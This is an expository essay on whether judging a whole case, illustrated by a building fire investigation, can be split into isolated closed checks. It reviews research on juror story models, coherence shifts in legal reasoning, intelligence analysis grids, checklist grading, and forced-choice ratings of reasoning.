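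In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher of psychology Jerry Fodor called the way people form beliefs "isotropic", meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. He also called it "Quinean", meaning that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

Isotropy makes it hard to decide what an isolated judge should see. The power company's log for that evening might matter to the fire, and so might the price of scrap copper, but only someone who knows the case well could see why. The Quinean feature is a problem even for a judge who is sent the right documents one at a time. Suppose the heater could explain the early smoke only if it was on all evening, and could fit the low meter reading only if it was off. Either fact alone is consistent with the heater as the cause, but together they rule it out.

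Fodor was describing what could matter in principle. In practice, investigators read a limited file, so no verdict depends on everything. But someone with an overview of the case has to choose what goes into the file.

Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher, defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration supporting a conclusion in one situation can count against it in another. In one of his examples, the fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same fact is a reason to believe that the object is blue.

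Testimony can switch from supporting a claim to counting against it in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fire began in the panel, and the neighbour is three times as likely to report smoke there if it did as if it didn't. His report raises the chance to 75%. But if he is covering for somebody, he may be three times as likely to report smoke there when the fire began elsewhere, and then the same report lowers the chance to 25%, whereas an undercutting defeater would only have made the report worthless and left the chance at 50%.

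Dancy's critics reply that the real reason is the full statement, "an honest neighbour reported smoke at the panel", and that this always counts the same way. If they are right, a checker can write the conditions into the claim and judge it in isolation. The disagreement is then about whether the list of conditions is finite.

### How jurors judge a case

These arguments concern what a good judgment may have to take into account, not whether people who consider a whole case judge it well. Psychologists have studied that second question closely in jurors.

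Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors build a story about what happened, held together by causes and motives, and then look for the verdict that best matches it, rather than simply adding up the evidence item by item. In interviews, people who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but they didn't differ systematically in how they understood the available verdicts.

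In a later essay, Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, list what makes a juror accept a story and feel confident in it:

- **Coverage.** The story accounts for much of the evidence from the trial. (This is not the coverage of extracted claims.)
- **Coherence.** The story has no contradictions, resembles what usually happens in the world, and has no important parts missing.
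- **Uniqueness.** No other story is also coherent.

"No other cause fits better" is a claim about uniqueness. A judge can't assess properties like uniqueness from one witness statement, because they belong to the story as a whole.

The essay applies this account to the trial of O. J. Simpson, a former American football player, for two murders. Investigators had found one victim's blood on socks in his bedroom. The prosecution treated the stain as evidence of guilt, arguing that Simpson left the socks there after the killings. In one of the defence's stories, the same stain was evidence of police misconduct, because a racist detective had planted the blood to frame him.

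The plausibility of these stories also depended on experiences unrelated to the trial. Hastie (1999) suggests in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* that many African Americans found the planting story easier to believe because they knew of more cases of police bigotry. He presents this as speculation, but it illustrates what Fodor meant by isotropy.

Pennington and Hastie also tested whether stories influence verdicts or only justify them afterwards. They had 130 students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences from each side. Some students heard a side's evidence in the order in which the events happened ("story order"), and others heard it in the order in which the witnesses had testified. The table gives the share who chose "guilty":

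| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Each side did better when its own evidence was easy to turn into a story. But all four groups heard the same sentences, so the evidence itself can't explain why 78% of one group voted to convict and only 31% of another did. Whichever verdict was right, most people in one of those two groups got it wrong.

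A combination rule that ignores order can fail to detect when true events are presented in the wrong order. Here, though, ignoring order would have been an advantage, because the rule would have given all four groups' evidence the same score.

In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that the ease of building a story changed verdicts even though people remembered the evidence equally well. They also compared two ways of asking. When people gave one judgment at the end of the case, the story model described their judgments best. When they gave a judgment after every block of evidence, simple adjustment models fitted better. A typical model of this kind is

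*J*ₖ = *J*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *J*ₖ₋₁)

where *J*ₖ is the judgment after block *k*, *s*ₖ is the verdict that the block suggests on its own, and *w*ₖ is the weight it gets. Asking for judgments piece by piece therefore changes how people reach them. But the experiments compared people's judgments with models and not with the truth about the case, so they don't tell us which way of asking produces better verdicts.

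Courts already combine stories with something close to closed checks. Hastie gave people from the Denver area four civil cases and a legal test for punitive damages. A company's conduct counted as reckless only if it met several conditions, such as that the company knew of a grave danger and ignored it. People usually began by building a story, and most then considered the legal conditions less thoroughly than the instructions required. A checker who put each condition to a separate judge would at least get an answer on each.

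### Ratings that follow the verdict

People's view of a whole case can also change how they see its parts. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave students an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, had gone bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posted a negative message about it online, and it sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper (which can be sued for libel) or a telephone system (which can't).

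The students first rated similar claims in isolation, in short scenarios about other companies and people. They then read the Quest case, gave a verdict, and rated the arguments again. The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 sided with Quest and 22 with Smith. The average ratings run from −5 (for Smith) to 5 (for Quest):

| | In isolation | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by students who chose Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
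| Average rating by students who chose Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Significant positive correlations, out of 21 | 2 | 20 |
| Correlation between the newspaper and telephone ratings | 0.28 | −0.65 |

The 21 correlations cover every pair among the six points and the verdict. When students judged the points in isolation, their view on one point did little to predict their views on the others. After they reached a verdict, nearly all the pairs were correlated. Three quarters of the students were very confident in their verdict, although the group was split almost evenly.

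Half of the 48 students also rated the arguments before giving a final verdict, and most of the shift had happened by then, so they weren't just defending a choice they had already made. *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) reports similar shifts when people were only trying to memorize or understand the case. Telling a judge to read the whole file but hold off deciding may therefore not keep the ratings independent.

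The influence can spread between points that have little to do with each other. In another of Holyoak and Simon's experiments, changing how favourable one argument was shifted people's ratings of all the others. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, by Simon, Snow and Read, reports experiments in which people's ratings of the facts changed to match when they changed their preferred verdict. Lee and Holyoak found the same effect outside law, in people choosing between two snacks, and it was larger when the choice was harder.

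The Quest case has no right answer, so these studies can't show whether the later ratings were less accurate. Some of the shift could be reasonable. If Smith's message was well founded, he is less likely to have written it out of spite, and the correlation between those two points rose only from 0.35 to 0.50. But whether Smith was spiteful has no obvious bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, and the correlation between those points rose from 0.03 to 0.47. The two groups had also read the same case, yet their ratings moved in opposite directions.

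Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, describe this process as mostly useful, because it lets people reach a decision from many conflicting clues, but say it produces bias when something false or overweighted dominates. They list several norms it can violate, including that reasoning should run only from evidence to conclusion, and that the assessment of one item shouldn't change because of an unrelated one. Isolated checks enforce both norms, because a judge who doesn't know the conclusion can't adjust an answer to suit it.

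Simon's research is therefore partly an argument for splitting. It matters most when a checker combines the answers, because six ratings that all reflect one early impression may be no more informative than one.

Removing bad evidence later doesn't solve the problem. When an appeal court finds that a jury heard inadmissible evidence, it may ask whether the remaining evidence is enough to convict. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* warns that the inadmissible item may have influenced how the jury assessed everything else. A checker who throws out one failed claim and keeps the same judge's other answers faces the same risk. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues for court procedures that reduce such errors.

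However, the students' isolated ratings weren't necessarily right. No verdict influenced them, but they also didn't reflect the details of the Quest case, some of which may have been good reasons to change a rating.

### Rating evidence in a grid

Intelligence agencies have a method designed to stop analysts from settling on a favourite story too early. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst fills in a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Each cell records whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, and the analyst tentatively prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A small grid for the fire might look like this:

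| Evidence | Panel | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| The panel is the most deeply burnt spot | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Air came through a broken window beside the panel | Consistent | Consistent |

The panel ranks first because the heater has one inconsistency. But if air fed the fire at the panel, the deep burning there no longer counts against the heater. The right entry in one row depends on the other row, so an analyst who fills in each cell separately will get it wrong. ACH tells analysts to reconsider the grid, which gives a careful analyst a chance to notice the error.

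David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They gave intelligence analysts a problem in which statistics determined the correct probability of each hypothesis. Some analysts had just been trained in ACH and used it, while others from the same intake worked however they liked.

The ACH group was better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, but the group using unstructured judgment gave slightly more accurate final probabilities. This is one of the few comparisons with a known right answer.

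A statistical correction helped far more than either approach. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. So combining separate answers by a rule can work well if the rule suits the problem. But the analysts received all the relevant evidence as statistics, so the experiment is weaker evidence about cases like the fire, where working out what is relevant is part of the job.

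### Checklists and overall ratings

People who grade essays, exams or AI answers also choose between a checklist of yes/no questions and one overall rating. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn each instruction into a checklist and use it to grade the response. Its grades agreed exactly with human preferences 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% when it scored responses directly.

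Checklists can also make graders more consistent with one another. *CheckEval* (2025), which splits grading criteria into yes/no questions, reports that average agreement between 12 language models rose by 0.45. Higher agreement doesn't show that the grades are more accurate, however, because graders who make the same mistakes also agree.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found that using checklists selectively tended to help models choose the better of two responses, but helped less consistently when models scored one response at a time. Saldivar and Slivinski's narrow checks of written-out solutions also had mixed results, helping mainly with hidden premises.

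Human graders can misjudge skill when they score with a checklist. *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced doctors in an exam where they interviewed people playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores, probably because they recognised the problem early and skipped questions that would have earned points.

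Checklists seem to suit tasks whose requirements people can write down in advance, such as a word limit or a safety procedure. They suit tasks less well when part of the skill is knowing which steps to leave out. A fire investigation involves both kinds of task. "Did the investigator photograph the panel before moving it?" belongs on a checklist, but a list that awards points for every test could rank a thorough beginner above an expert who saw at once which tests mattered.

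### Thinking in subproblems

A supporter of splitting can object that nobody judges everything at once. People who multiply 14 by 23 in their heads usually work out 14 × 20 and 14 × 3 and add the results. Harder problems seem to work the same way. The investigator asks where the burning is deepest, then whether anything else could explain it, then when the window broke. If he reaches "No other cause fits better" through a series of small questions, perhaps a checker could put those questions to separate judges.

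This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an expert's overall judgment has no parts. But the investigator works out his questions as he goes. He asks when the window broke only because he has noticed that it is broken and realised that air might have fed the fire. Each answer changes what he asks next, and he can drop a question that turns out to be badly posed. A checker who writes all the questions in advance can't make these changes.

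A toy model illustrates how much it could matter to choose each question in light of earlier answers. Suppose someone starts with one unit of understanding, and each answer adds 10% of what they understood when they wrote the question. After 20 questions, someone who uses every answer to choose the next question has 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 units, while someone who wrote all 20 questions at the start has 1 + 20 × 0.1, or 3 units. Real progress is much less regular, but the gap grows with the number of questions.

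Judges working in sequence could recover some of this by passing on what they have learned. But they would have to put it into words, and some of what the investigator knows comes from having seen hundreds of burnt buildings. Reading the notes would also take time, as it did in the 2018 programming relay.

Checking may need less of this back-and-forth than investigating does, because the investigator has already found his questions and can write them down with the answers. A judge can then check the claim "The window broke after the fire" without knowing what led the investigator to it. But the judge can't tell from the list whether the investigator should have asked something else.

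### A closed question about the whole

A question can also have a fixed set of answers without being about a small claim. "Which of these two reports is better reasoned?" has only two possible answers, but the judge has to read both reports to choose. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people answer questions like this.

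The researchers collected 279 written arguments, averaging 162 words, from teams who had worked on 17 problems. Some problems tested logic or probability, and others involved tasks such as working out where someone took a photograph. Raters read a problem and two teams' arguments, then chose the argument with the better justification. They didn't know how accurate each answer was or how many people had been on the team. The researchers measured the raters' accuracy by how often they chose the argument from the team with the more accurate answer, leaving out pairs whose answers were equally accurate.

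The 218 novices were online workers who received almost no guidance. They chose the argument for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six experts with a background in logic or the psychology of reasoning did so 74.4% of the time on nine of the problems. Novices agreed with each other on 70.6% of pairs, and experts on 81.0%.

The averages hide large differences between problems. Here are some of them:

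| Problem | Average accuracy of the teams' answers | Novices chose the better answer | Experts chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Find the flaw in an argument (first problem) | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Find the flaw in an argument (second problem) | 86% | 36% | – |
| Draw conclusions from syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Locate a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% |
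| Update a probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |

This shows that answers to closed questions about a whole argument can be informative, even when the people answering have no training. It is weaker evidence that the raters were judging the reasoning. On the visual pattern, for example, a rater could probably work out the solution and pick whichever team had found it. Longer arguments also tended to support better answers, although the raters' choices predicted accuracy better than length did.

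A judgment of the whole can miss an error, as the probability problem shows. Two groups have 100 people each. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. A person drawn at random from the two groups has no licence. The chance that this person is from group A is 80/120, or 67%, because 80 people in group A and 40 in group B have no licence. One team gave roughly this calculation in a few lines. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem with all its symbols and got 25%, because it had calculated the chance for someone who *does* have a licence.

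The experts did no better than chance on this problem as a whole. But the second team's mistake was in one step, and a judge asked only "Does this calculation use the share of people without a licence?" would have had a good chance of finding it.

Comparisons are also quick. Novices took a median of about nine seconds per choice, mostly because they had already read the arguments in earlier pairs. Comparing every pair of 16 arguments would take 120 choices, but Marcoci and colleagues found that they could skip many of them with little loss of accuracy by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A sorting method based on this assumption needs only about 50 comparisons.

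For the fire, the checker could have somebody write the best possible case for each cause from the same file, then ask a judge which of two cases is better. The judge would read each case whole, and so could use evidence that is spread thinly across it, as it was in some of Ought's film reviews. If the candidates were the panel, the heater, a cigarette and arson, the panel would have to win three comparisons. If judges are right 74.4% of the time and make independent mistakes, a panel that really is the best explanation would win all three only 41% of the time. Several judges could vote on each comparison to improve on this, but each would have to read the cases in full, and they could compare only the causes somebody had thought to include.
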